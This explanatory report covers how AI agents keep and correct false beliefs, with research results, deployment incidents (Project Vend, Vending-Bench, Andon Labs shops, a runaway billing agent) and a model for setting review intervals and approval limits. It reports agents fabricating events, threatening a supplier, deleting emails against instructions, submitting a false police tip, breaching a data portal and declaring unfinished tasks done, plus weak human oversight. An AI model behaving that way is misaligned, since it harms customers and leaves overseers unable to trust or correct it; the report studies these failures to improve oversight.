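Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, measured this problem in long simulated conversations. In one, an agent checks that a software library is valid and remembers the result. Many sessions later, the user mentions that a signing key has been revoked, but not that the library depends on it through a chain of other software. An agent that stored memories as separate facts published 62% of the items that had become invalid in this indirect way. The researchers' method, Tether, stores each conclusion with a list of what it rests on and marks the conclusion as unsettled when anything on the list fails. With Tether,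 the agent published 0.3% of such items and made 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything.

Truth maintenance is an old AI technique for tracking which conclusions depend on which premises, and *PACMI* (2026) also applies it to agents' memories. It works only if the lists of premises are complete. When users stated a dependency in a different session from the check, Tether's agent published 9% to 22% of the invalid items. Discarding every earlier conclusion after any failure was as safe as Tether in the main experiment but required 32% more checks. An operator whose agent keeps no such lists can do the same by marking every note about returns as unchecked, including notes from before the policy change, because they also depend on the old rule.

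Someone or something then has to work out the correct replacement. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that store facts derived from a person's records, such as a list of "important contacts" defined by the number of recent meetings, and then changed the definitions. A memory that never detected the change gave the right answer for 7.5% of the affected items. One that detected nearly every change and used the model Qwen3.5-9B to derive the items again got 6.7% right, while a fixed program got all of them right. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came close to the program when it could read every relevant record, but it needed up to 44,357 tokens per item. The retailer should therefore use a program to rebuild the list of late claimants from its order records.

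The agent can also relearn the belief from its log of past decisions. *Belief Memory* (2026) describes a "self-reinforcing error", in which an agent acts on a stored conclusion and its own actions produce what looks like further evidence. The refund agent's log now contains ten days of decisions based on the old windows, so the old rule may return if the agent writes its next summary from that log.

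### Correcting the outside world

A program can find the affected decisions by applying the new policy to every request since the change. When the repaired agent decides the 40 refused requests again, it has to use the date of each original request instead of today's date. If those requests were spread evenly over the ten days and over purchase ages from 31 to 60 days, about seven of the purchases would now be more than 60 days old, and an agent using today's date would refuse them again even under the correct rule.

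The wrongful approvals are harder to reverse because the retailer has already paid the money and may reasonably decide not to ask for it back. In that case, the repair is to record the loss and the reason for it.

In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) tested how well agents repair such damage. They collected 129 mistakes that agents had made on their own, restored the situation just after each one, and let up to 12 models continue. A complete recovery meant undoing the mistake, damaging nothing else and finishing the task. In the customer-service tasks, the agent also had to tell the customer about the mistake. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, recovered completely in 16% of its runs without help and in 27% with a repair plan. Telling models that they had made a mistake, or where it was, made little difference for most of them.

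The researchers proved that 15 of these mistakes were impossible to undo and found no repair for another 57. On mistakes with a known repair, the best model recovered completely in only 54% of runs with a plan, in the two benchmarks that every model attempted. In a set of simulated everyday apps, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own test still left the original mistake in place, in some cases a duplicate payment. The operator should therefore give the refund agent a specific plan that lists each order, what is owed on it and what to tell the customer.

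### When a cleaner history makes things worse

*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when someone edits an agent's history to stop old mistakes from misleading it but leaves the environment unchanged.

In their first experiment, an agent had to fill in a plan, such as a week of meals and venues, and had entered a wrong value. The researchers froze 319 such situations and gave each to GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 with four versions of the history, all of which left the wrong value in the plan. They then measured how many of the next two or three unfinished entries, which usually included the wrong one, were correct at the end.

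| History the model received | Entries correct at the end |
|---|---|
| Original history | 50% |
| Original history plus an irrelevant note | 51% |
| Original history plus a note giving the mistake and the right value | 66% |
| History edited to show that the agent had entered the right value | 44% |

The last two versions contain the same correct value, so seeing the answer isn't enough to help. The edited history also implies that the entry needs no more work, but that can't explain the whole loss, because most of it came from entries the edit didn't mention.

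The second experiment varied the environment too. It used 65 tasks in simulated apps, in which an agent had just written something to a database. The researchers set whether the history reported success or failure independently of whether the database contained the change. The table shows how often the two models then completed the whole task.

| The history reports that the write | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
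|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 28% | 49% |
| Failed | 45% | 38% |

A report of success helped if it was true but hurt if it was false, and five of eight models clearly showed both effects when tested separately. A false report of failure also led to duplicates. In tasks where the write added a new database row, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of runs after such a report, compared with 4% after a true report of success.

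The first experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of truth, because the helpful note and the false history also differed in position, apparent author and whether the work was presented as unfinished. The note also contained a verified answer, which an operator may not have. The database experiment is more direct evidence, though its two reports also differed in wording.

The refund agent's log should keep the original refusal and add a line such as "Refused on day 3 under the old rule; refund still owed." Once the payment goes through, a second line should record it. Changing the refusal to an approval before anyone has paid the customer would create the same mismatch that did harm in both experiments.

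### Restoring an earlier checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's state that it can return to after a mistake. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) saved both the agent's context and its working files, and let the agent keep a short account of the failed attempt when it went back. They tested GPT-5.4 on 82 long engineering tasks, then removed one part of the method at a time.

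| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Carry on without restoring anything | 62.2% |
| Restore context and files, keep an account of the failure | 87.8% |
| The same, but leave the files as they are | 43.9% |
| The same, but leave the context as it is | 65.9% |
| The same, but keep no account of the failure | 51.2% |

Restoring the context but not the files was worse than restoring nothing. This fits the results of Pakhomov and colleagues, since after such a restore the agent's history no longer matches the files.

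Restoring everything but forgetting the failure was also worse than carrying on, because the agent returns to the same situation with the same information. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) found that small models repeated a failed call 2.6 times as often when the software deleted it from their context before they retried as when it stayed there. Leaving the exact call in the context still made the models more likely to repeat it than before the attempt, but replacing it with a description of the failure removed 76% of that increase. These models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger ones. But *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit from combining restoration with lessons from the failure in the much larger DeepSeek-V3. On simulated science tasks, it succeeded 69.4% of the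 time with restoration alone, 70.5% with lessons alone and 76.8% with both.

Restoring a checkpoint is enough when the checkpoint is older than the false belief, covers everything the agent changed, and leaves the agent with an account of what went wrong. A coding agent that misread an instruction and deleted files in its own workspace can meet all three conditions. The refund agent can't meet the first two. The 30-day rule was true before the change, so every earlier checkpoint contains it, and no checkpoint can reverse a payment. If the operator restores one of those checkpoints for some other reason after day 10, the old policy note will return and someone will have to correct it again.

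A restored agent may also repeat a payment. Wang and colleagues point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that it can write a slightly different request, which the server treats as new. The payment software should therefore identify each refund by its order and item, not by the text of the request, and refuse to pay the same one twice.

### Making the correction last

| Where the correction is | How soon it works | What it reaches | How it gets lost |
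|---|---|---|---|
| Context | On the next request | The current session | The session ends, or the software shortens the context |
| Memory | When the agent next retrieves it | Every session that uses the same memory | The agent retrieves an older note or overwrites the new one |
| Weights | After training and testing, which takes hours at best | Every task that uses the new model | Later training or editing erases it |

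Correcting an agent in conversation may do little for later sessions if the false note stays in its memory. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tested personal assistants that had saved users' false claims. When users retracted a claim in conversation, one assistant's failure rate on later tasks fell only from 36.3% to 33.6%. Editing the saved notes lowered it to 30.3%.

Storing a lesson doesn't always make a repair last either. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) follows agents that repaired a mistake and then met the same task again. With a stored lesson, 76.9% of the repairs held at the second encounter and 67.3% held through the third. Without one, the figures were 52.4% and 42.9%. Evidence over longer periods is scarce, and *Harness the Memory* (2026) notes that its benchmarks don't test whether an agent can repair its own stored errors across many sessions.

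Changes to the weights have the widest effects but are the hardest to contain. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) describes how repeated edits to single facts can erase earlier edits and damage general abilities. An edit should also change the facts that follow from it and no others, a problem that *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) addresses. For example, a new return window for clothing should change the last return date for a coat but not for a camera.

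### Keeping rules separate from situations

*EvoBelief*, from October 2026, describes a two-part memory designed to make false rules easy to find and remove. The first part records the current situation and is reset for each task, while the second holds lasting rules about how the environment works. For the refund agent, "this customer still has the jacket" belongs in the first part and "clothing has a 60-day window" in the second.

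Each rule has the form

$$C \wedge A \Rightarrow Y,$$

which means that if condition $C$ holds and the agent takes action $A$, it will observe result $Y$. The system predicts the result of an action beforehand. If the prediction fails, it proposes one or more rules that could explain why, then tests them on later results or by experiment. A new rule can't guide ordinary decisions until it has succeeded in enough separate tasks and tests and with enough different objects. The event that suggested the rule isn't enough to establish it, and successes that came from following the rule don't count as new support. This guards against self-reinforcing errors.

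The system links every rule to its evidence. After a counterexample, it narrows the rule to the cases that the remaining evidence supports. If too little evidence remains, the rule stops influencing decisions. The system retires the rule after repeated counterexamples if no support is left.

In one household task, an agent had to cool a mug. It had already learned from bread and lettuce that cooling works only at an open fridge, so it walked there first and finished in ten decisions. The same agent without learned rules tried to cool the mug from across the room and never recovered. Over 134 such tasks, the rules raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate from 42.5% to 66.4% and GPT-5.4's from 44.8% to 76.1%. The gains shrank to about 11 and 22 points when the agents with and without rules could also recall earlier actions and their results.

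A test with locked doors is closer to the refund agent's problem. Halfway through a series of 40 episodes, the key that opened the door changed without announcement. In three versions of the puzzle, agents with learned rules succeeded in 62–83% of episodes before the switch and 78–95% after it. Agents with learned rules also solved 69.6% of new instances of the two harder versions, compared with 1.3% for agents without them.

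In these environments the agent could see the results of its actions, and a few tests could establish a rule. The refund agent gets no complaints about headphones, so it would never drop its false rule about electronics this way. The retailer's published policy should therefore override any rule the agent infers, but the record format is still useful. From an entry such as "Clothing: 60 days. Source: policy page, checked on day 10", the next person can see what to check and when the rule was last confirmed.

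### Testing whether the repair is finished

The operator should first repeat the situation in a new session, without mentioning the correction, using a copy of the agent that can't issue refunds. The copy should approve a refund for a jacket on day 45 but not on day 70, and for headphones on day 10 but not on day 20. Some requests should come from customers on the old list of late claimants, because their names may lead the agent to retrieve the old summary.

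The operator should then check the payment records rather than rely on the agent's report. In the episodes from which Pakhomov and colleagues drew their first experiment, agents declared 1,074 tasks finished. In 393 of them, the environment still held a wrong value that the agent's own receipt had confirmed as set. For the refund agent, each of the 40 wrongly refused customers should have exactly one refund or a recorded reason for having none, such as no longer owning the jacket. The accounts should list the 40 wrongful approvals, with a decision about each.

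The operator needs to repeat both checks after the agent next summarises its memory, because agents sometimes undo their own repairs. In one of the benchmarks that Dokme and colleagues used, 13 of the 84 runs that corrected a mistake with the help of a plan later reversed the correction. If the new session fails, some record still contains the old rule and the operator has to return to the first step. If the session passes but the payments are wrong, the belief is gone and the operator only has to correct its effects.

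## How long mistakes have lasted in real and simulated deployments

To measure a correction time, an operator has to know when a belief became false and when the agent stopped acting on it. Published accounts of deployed agents rarely give both dates. They usually describe what an agent did, so readers have to infer what it believed. Some of the most detailed accounts come from companies that had AI agents run small shops as experiments and reported what went wrong.

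### Project Vend's first phase

In spring 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let an agent run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first month or so. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was Claude Sonnet 3.7 with tools for searching the web, keeping notes and changing prices. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, restocked the fridge and played the wholesaler. The customers were Anthropic employees, who wrote to Claudius on Slack.

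Claudius had much better feedback than the refund agent. Its customers could write as soon as they saw a mistake, and they explained what was wrong. One asked why it offered a 25% employee discount when 99% of its customers were employees. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would eliminate discount codes. It was offering them again within days. Anthropic doesn't say how long the discount had existed before the employee objected, so the total correction time is unknown.

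Anthropic suggests two causes for the relapse. Claudius had trouble learning and remembering, and its training as a helpful assistant probably made it too willing to grant requests. The two causes call for different remedies, and an operator could tell them apart by putting the decision to end discounts in the agent's context before each new request. If the agent still gave discounts, memory wouldn't be the main problem.

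Claudius also kept selling Coke Zero for $3.00 after a customer pointed out that employees could take the same drink for free from a fridge next to it. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes, which had become a craze in the office, without researching what they cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought many metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. Anthropic doesn't report who first noticed these losses or how soon.

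For a time, Claudius also told customers to send payments to an account it had invented. It could have discovered the mistake by checking for missing payments, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it did, who found the error or how long it lasted.

The mistake with the clearest dates began on the afternoon of 31 March, when Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real employee there pointed out the error, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff.

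The episode ended on 1 April, after Claudius worked out that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes then described a meeting that never took place, in which security staff told it that someone had modified it to believe it was a person, as a joke. Claudius had stopped behaving like a person within a day and a half, but only after replacing one false belief with another. An operator watching only its behaviour would have counted this as a full recovery. Anthropic doesn't know what set off the episode or how Claudius got out of it.

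### Project Vend's second phase

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) describes a rebuilt shop. Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced the older model. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item, and it had a database of customers and orders and a browser for comparing suppliers. Its instructions were to research the price and delivery time before answering a customer's request for a new product.

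These changes let Claudius find some errors before it acted on them. In the first phase, a customer's comment or a falling balance might reveal that a price was too low, but only after Claudius had offered it. Once Claudius could see an item's cost, it could catch the same error before making a sale.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes Anthropic's chart of the shop's weekly profits, which shows heavy losses in April and May 2025 and steady profits from October. The shop took about six months to become regularly profitable. That period reflects how long people took to rebuild the agent, Claudius, which might never have corrected its pricing by itself.

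Anthropic considers the fixed procedures among the most effective changes, but the model, tools and instructions all changed during the same months, so it is hard to tell which helped most. Employees had also begun to tire of asking for discounts, which would have raised profits even if Claudius had learned nothing.

Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, partly to stop it giving so much away, but this worked badly. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, while refunds tripled and store credit doubled. Cash approved Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. An operator who tracked only discounts would have thought the problem was nearly solved. Anthropic notes that the two agents shared many blind spots because they ran on the same underlying model.

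The same weakness showed when an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents treated the contract as legal and prepared to go ahead. Another employee then told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans such contracts, and Cash cancelled the plan. Nothing in the shop's sales or messages would have revealed the problem in time, so the correction depended on a person who happened to know the law. Anthropic doesn't say how long the plan lasted.

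Employees also supplied false information. One claimed that a whole part of the company had voted to name the manager "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted this without evidence. After someone suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", it announced that an employee called Mihir was the new chief executive. The project's overseers had to restore control to Cash. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that when Anthropic later let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test the shop, they talked the agent into giving away its entire stock. More feedback of this kind would have made the agent's beliefs less accurate.

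Anthropic's staff sometimes woke to find that Claudius and Cash had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". This wasn't clearly a false belief, but it shows that even an obvious fault can continue overnight when the only people who would notice it are asleep. Anthropic eventually stopped these conversations with firmer instructions.

### Vending-Bench

Andon Labs had already tested similar agents in a simulation. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had language models run a vending machine, placing orders, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each run could exceed 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went wrong. Some models misread delivery schedules or forgot orders, and others drifted into long, irrelevant exchanges and rarely recovered.

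In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet concluded too early that an order had arrived. Its attempts to stock the machine failed, which was immediate evidence that the goods weren't there. Waiting would have solved the problem, but the model also wrongly believed that ten days without sales meant the business had failed, so it decided to close the shop. This second belief did the lasting damage because it led the model to stop the work that could have proved it wrong.

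Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these failures and when the context filled up, so a larger context wouldn't necessarily have prevented them. The models are old, and newer ones may recover more often, but the benchmark's scores can't confirm this because they measure money. An agent that misread delivery dates for a month could finish with a larger balance than one that made a single bad order and corrected it the next day.

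### Andon Labs' later shops

Andon Labs has since moved from simulations and office fridges to shops open to the public. In San Francisco, it gave $100,000 and a three-year lease to Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and told it to make a profit. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna wrote an attendance policy for its staff and then lost track of it. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training for months but never applied the policy.

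Luna recommended dismissing the worker only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still suitable. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said a human manager would probably have acted much sooner.

Luna had plenty of evidence about the worker, since it had responded to the lateness, but it lacked the policy, which it had written itself and could have found by searching. More frequent reports of lateness might not have helped, but software that showed Luna the policy with each report might have. Stan doesn't give the date of the policy or of Andon Labs' first concern, so "months" is the most precise figure available. Leniency may also explain part of the delay, as it may have with Claudius's discounts.

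Another Andon Labs agent, Mona, ran a café in Stockholm. Willison (2026) quotes the company's account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs in the first week of inventory although the café had no stove. When staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, and the staff had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. The first correction thus exposed a second false belief, that the oven would work. The account doesn't include how long either correction took.

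Slashdot reports that the San Francisco shop was still losing money in September 2026. The agent can infer from a loss that something is wrong, but the cause could be the stock, the prices, the opening hours or the location. A loss is therefore weak evidence against any one belief, however often the agent checks its balance.

### Mistakes that grow within minutes

Running a shop takes few decisions an hour, but an agent that sets its own pace can do a lot of damage before anyone checks on it. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), by Google's security firm Mandiant, describes an accounting agent that ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges. Pogorelec's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) takes its headline from this case.

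Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, relays an incident at a financial company that had assigned an agent to resolve anomalies in its ledger and allowed it to change the billing databases. The agent encountered a corrupted null value, a damaged marker for an empty field, and its tool for formatting the record failed. It then repeatedly tried to force a correction, making more than 15,000 paid calls to other software in under an hour and disrupting live transactions.

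The agent acted as though another attempt would repair the record. Each failure quickly provided evidence against this, but the mistake lasted because the agent apparently never took that evidence into account. Churchill doesn't say who caught the agent, what the error messages contained or whether the agent ever recorded that its approach wasn't working.

The agent was making more than 250 calls a minute, at a cost of over $800 a minute. Checking the bill would have been far too slow to catch this. On Amazon's cloud, for example, a log records a call within minutes, but InfoQ (2026) reports that the cost appears in the billing data a day later. At that rate, an agent could spend at least $1.2 million in a day. An alert on the number of calls could have reached someone after the agent had spent a few thousand dollars, and a spending limit could have stopped the agent automatically.

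Churchill argues that no adversarial testing would have caught this fault, because nobody attacked the agent. The company might have caught it with an ordinary test, by giving a copy of the agent one damaged record and counting its calls over the next few minutes.

Someone who is watching can stop an agent quickly, though not always before it does harm. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting on her inbox. It began deleting emails anyway, and Yue had to switch off her computer to stop it. According to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, Yue explained that the real inbox was so large that the agent lost the original instruction. She had first tested the agent on a dummy inbox, which was too small to reveal the fault. ICAEW doesn't report how long the agent had been deleting emails before Yue stopped it.

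### Overseers who found out months later

Two incidents from 2026 show how long overseers can take to learn of an agent's actions. In July a Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune reported in October that the police had criticised the delay of about two months in detecting and reporting it. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and Information Age reported in November that the government wasn't told until September. Neither unwanted action clearly came from a false belief, so the incidents show only the overseers' delay, which may include time between a company's discovery and its report.

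### The delays compared

| Case | What the delay measures | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting agent's loop | From the first repeated calls until someone caught it | Under an hour |
| Claudius and Cash's messages | From the start until staff woke up | Up to a night |
| Claudius's claim to be a person | From the invented conversation to normal behaviour | At most a day and a half |
| Claudius's discounts | From the promise to stop until they returned | Days |
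| False police tip | From submission until detection and report | About two months |
| Medicare portal breach | From the breach until the government knew | About three months |
| Luna's attendance policy | From losing track of the policy until Andon Labs intervened | Months |
| Claudius's losses | From the first heavy losses to steady profits | About six months |
| Claudius's invented payment account | From the first wrong instruction until the last | "For a time" |
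| Onion contract, Mona's eggs, Yue's inbox | From the mistake until a person stepped in | Not reported |

These figures can't be averaged because they measure different things. The discount figure is how long a repair lasted, while the figure for Claudius's losses includes months of engineering. Calendar time also doesn't show how much each agent did. At 200 decisions a day, the refund agent would need 75 days to match the number of calls the accounting agent made in under an hour.

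The table is also a poor guide to how long a typical mistake lasts, because companies seldom publish mistakes that they or their agents corrected promptly. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes, of which 95 last ten minutes and five last three months. If only those five become public, the typical mistake will appear to last three months instead of ten minutes. The table could also understate how long mistakes last, because it can't include those that nobody has noticed, and some of them may have lasted the longest.

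Most of the shop cases come from experiments by two companies. Their staff watched the agents closely and wrote down what happened, so they probably noticed some faults sooner than a busy retailer would. They also provoked faults on purpose, which ordinary customers do less often.

An operator can collect better evidence from their own agent by recording, for every mistake, when the belief became false, when contrary evidence first reached the agent, when someone noticed and when the agent's behaviour changed. The record should include mistakes corrected within minutes. If it is unclear when the belief became false, the operator can often find out by looking through old decisions for the first one the belief affected.

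## Setting how often people check and what must wait for approval

An operator who keeps such records can estimate how often the agent acquires a mistaken model and how much each one costs per day. The operator can then use these estimates, along with the price and reliability of a review, to find the cheapest review interval, which is the time between checks of the agent's work by people or an independent system. However often people check, some actions still need approval beforehand or an automatic limit.

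### Deriving the review interval

Suppose mistakes begin at random, an average of $L$ per day, and each costs $H$ a day until a review finds it. A review happens every $t$ days, costs $C$, and finds an existing mistake with probability $d$.

A mistake can begin at any moment between two reviews, so it waits $t/2$ days on average for the next one. *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* gives the same average for machine failures that only an inspection can reveal. Each time a review misses the mistake, it lasts another $t$ days, and the average number of misses is $1/d - 1$. Its average duration is therefore

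$$\frac{t}{2} + \left(\frac{1}{d} - 1\right)t = \left(\frac{1}{d} - \frac{1}{2}\right)t.$$

Adding the cost of the reviews gives a daily cost of

$$\frac{C}{t} + L H t\left(\frac{1}{d} - \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

Longer intervals make the first term smaller and the second larger. The sum is lowest at

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{C}{L H \left(\frac{1}{d} - \frac{1}{2}\right)}},$$

where the two terms are equal. This gives operators a rough check that needs no formula. If undiscovered mistakes cost much more than the reviews do, people should review more often.

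The formula holds if mistakes begin at a steady rate, each does the same harm every day until a review finds it, and only a review can find it. Every review must also have the same chance of finding a mistake, even if earlier reviews missed it. This condition is the most likely to fail. A supervisor who also believes in the 30-day return window will miss the refund agent's mistake every time, and more frequent reviews won't help. Slow repairs don't change the best interval between reviews, because they add the same harm however often people check.

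Maintenance engineers have studied this problem for decades. *A Note on Computing Periodic Inspection Policies* describes periodic inspection as the most common policy and, in some models, the best one. Finding the exact interval requires a numerical search and knowledge of how failures are distributed over time, so the note proposes a simple approximation. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives an exact solution for tests that take time and can miss a failure, and *Inspection Policies* surveys other models of imperfect inspection. The closest match to an agent's decisions is a production line that inspectors sample at random. For that problem, Hryniewicz and Deeb (2008) first choose how to sample at each inspection, then how long to wait between inspections.

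### The refund agent's interval

Suppose each wrong refund decision costs the retailer $60. The outdated return policy causes eight extra wrong decisions a day, so $H$ is $480. The retailer's records suggest that a mistake of this size begins about once every 50 days, so $L$ is 1/50. For each review, a supervisor checks 100 of the latest day's 200 decisions, which costs $400 at five minutes per decision and $48 an hour.

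The supervisor raises the alarm on finding five or more wrong decisions. At the usual error rate of 2%, this happens by chance in 5% of reviews. At 6%, it happens in 72.3% of them, so

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{400}{0.02 \times 480 \times (1/0.723 - 0.5)}} \approx 6.9 \text{ days}.$$

A weekly review is therefore close to ideal. Reviews and undiscovered mistakes each cost about $58 a day, and a typical mistake lasts six days and costs $2,900. The supervisor should take the whole sample from the most recent day. If the 100 decisions were spread over the past week, a mistake that began two days ago would affect fewer than a third of them, and the review would be less likely to find it.

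The table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Change | Chance that a review finds the mistake | Best interval | Total cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 6.9 days | $116 |
| The review costs $100 | 72% | 3.4 days | $58 |
| Each wrong decision costs $240 | 72% | 3.4 days | $233 |
| A mistake begins every 200 days | 72% | 13.7 days | $58 |
| The supervisor recognises the mistake from a single case | 98% | 9.0 days | $89 |
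| The supervisor overlooks half of the wrong decisions | 18% | 2.9 days | $277 |
| Only the four wrongful approvals a day remain | 37% | 6.2 days | $130 |
| The supervisor checks 50 decisions for $200 and raises the alarm at three | 58% | 4.1 days | $97 |

Because of the square root, a fourfold change in the cost of a review, the harm or the rate of mistakes only halves or doubles the interval between reviews. Reviewing twice as often as the formula recommends, or half as often, raises the total cost only 25% above its minimum. This small effect is helpful because the rate of mistakes is usually the hardest figure to estimate. Even if good reviews have found no such mistake in 150 days, the true rate could be as high as one every 50 days.

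A supervisor who overlooks half of the wrong decisions finds only three in a typical sample instead of six, so the count rarely reaches the alarm threshold of five. Lowering the threshold to three would raise the chance of finding the mistake to 58%, with false alarms in 8% of reviews. The operator can measure the supervisor's accuracy by adding a few decisions already known to be wrong to each sample. It also helps if the supervisor asks what the wrong decisions have in common. Two jackets refused on day 45 are enough to prompt a question about the return window, even in a sample with only four errors.

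A less harmful mistake doesn't always justify fewer reviews. If someone corrects the return window for clothing but not for electronics, the harm falls by half, but the best interval between reviews gets shorter because the remaining mistake is harder to notice. At that interval, the mistake lasts nearly two weeks on average.

Smaller, more frequent reviews are cheaper in this example if arranging a review costs nothing extra, but they produce a false alarm about every 53 days instead of every 135. If the supervisor checked ten decisions a day and added up the evidence with CUSUM, the total cost would be about $100 a day, with a false alarm every 50 days.

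### When the agent has other feedback

The formula leaves out complaints, which can end a mistake before the next review. Suppose complaints expose each mistake at a random time, on average eight days after it begins. Without reviews, mistakes would cost the retailer $77 a day. Reviewing about every four weeks would be best, but it would save only about $1 a day. If complaints took two months on average, the best interval would be seven and a half days, almost the same as with no complaints.

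Reviews are most valuable where the agent's own feedback is slow or missing. They may not be worthwhile for mistakes that other feedback reveals quickly. *A Criterion for the Economic Application of Imperfect Inspections* gives a rule for deciding whether an inspection is worthwhile, based on the penalty costs and the chance of detecting a failure.

The refund agent's supervisor should spend most of each review on refunds the agent approved, because customers complain only about refusals. An agent that ignores complaints needs as many outside checks as one that receives none.

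### When no interval is short enough

Reviews limit harm that builds up over time, but they can't reduce harm that is complete as soon as the agent acts. If an agent deletes the only copy of a customer database, a reviewer who finds the mistake an hour later can't bring back the data.

Such actions need approval first. If an action has probability $p$ of being wrong, a wrong one causes a loss of $S$, and the approver catches wrong ones with probability $q$, then approval is worth its cost $a$ when

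$$p\,q\,S > a.$$

If a supervisor's five-minute review costs $4, 2% of decisions are wrong and the supervisor catches 90% of those errors, approval is worth requiring when a mistake would lose more than about $220. An ordinary $60 refund can go ahead without approval, even if the retailer never recovers the money, but a $500 refund should wait for approval. The retailer could also delay all payments by a day. Staff could then cancel a wrong approval found within that time, even if the payment would have been irreversible once sent.

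Approving every irreversible action may take little work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message) that customers' agents had made through the company's public interface. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day would need about eight approvals. The figure is approximate, because Claude judged each call in isolation and some actions may have been simulations. It also averages over many kinds of agent, and nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where version control makes many changes easy to undo.

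The person approving an action may need to know more than the action itself. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which a user asked Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computer cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. An approver who saw only the delete command wouldn't know whether it was the right job. The request for approval should include the evidence for the choice, such as the name the user gave and the job's owner.

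### Automatic limits for fast agents

Fast agents need limits that work without a person. The looping accounting agent was spending about $1.2 million a day. If such a loop began once a year and a $400 review always caught it, the formula would give a review interval of 12 hours, and the agent would spend $300,000 on average before each loop was caught. Few companies could accept that loss, even though 12 hours is the cheapest interval.

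A spending limit of $1,000 a day would reduce $H$ to $1,000, and the best interval between checks would become 17 days. If reaching the limit also stopped the agent until someone restarted it, the total loss would stop at $1,000. A limit is useful even to an operator who can't estimate how much harm a mistake might do, because it sets a maximum.

Agents also need limits on how many times they can repeat an action. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer at the hearing technology company Starkey Hearing, warns that an agent can make a wrong decision worse by continuing to act on it. Venkata gives the example of an agent that tries to repair a faulty service, perhaps by restarting it. If the agent is wrong about the cause, each attempt can add to the damage.

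In Claude Code, an automated reviewer can block an action and give the agent a reason, and the agent then usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, the software stops the agent and prompts a person, or ends the session if the agent is running unattended. The limit of 20 is needed because an agent that alternates between permitted and blocked actions would never reach three blocks in a row.

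The limits belong in the software around the agent, where the agent's false beliefs can't affect them. The retailer could have the payment software stop the refund agent after three identical failures, or when a day's payments reach twice the usual amount. Neither limit would detect that the agent is using an outdated return policy, because it still decides 200 requests a day and its payments hardly change. Only checking the agent's decisions can find that kind of mistake.

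### Approving every action

Requiring approval for every action is the only arrangement in which a person sees every mistake before it does harm, including mistakes in actions that nobody had listed as risky. It suits a new agent whose error rate nobody knows yet, or one that acts only a few times a day.

Requiring approval for the refund agent's decisions would cost more than it could save, even if the supervisors never missed an error. Checking 200 decisions a day at five minutes each takes nearly 17 hours and costs $800. All the agent's wrong decisions together cost $240 on a normal day and $720 under the outdated policy.

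Supervisors who approve many actions stop reading them carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of these requests were probably safe, so the high rate doesn't prove that users were careless. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

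Anthropic got better evidence about attention by paying 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The share was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

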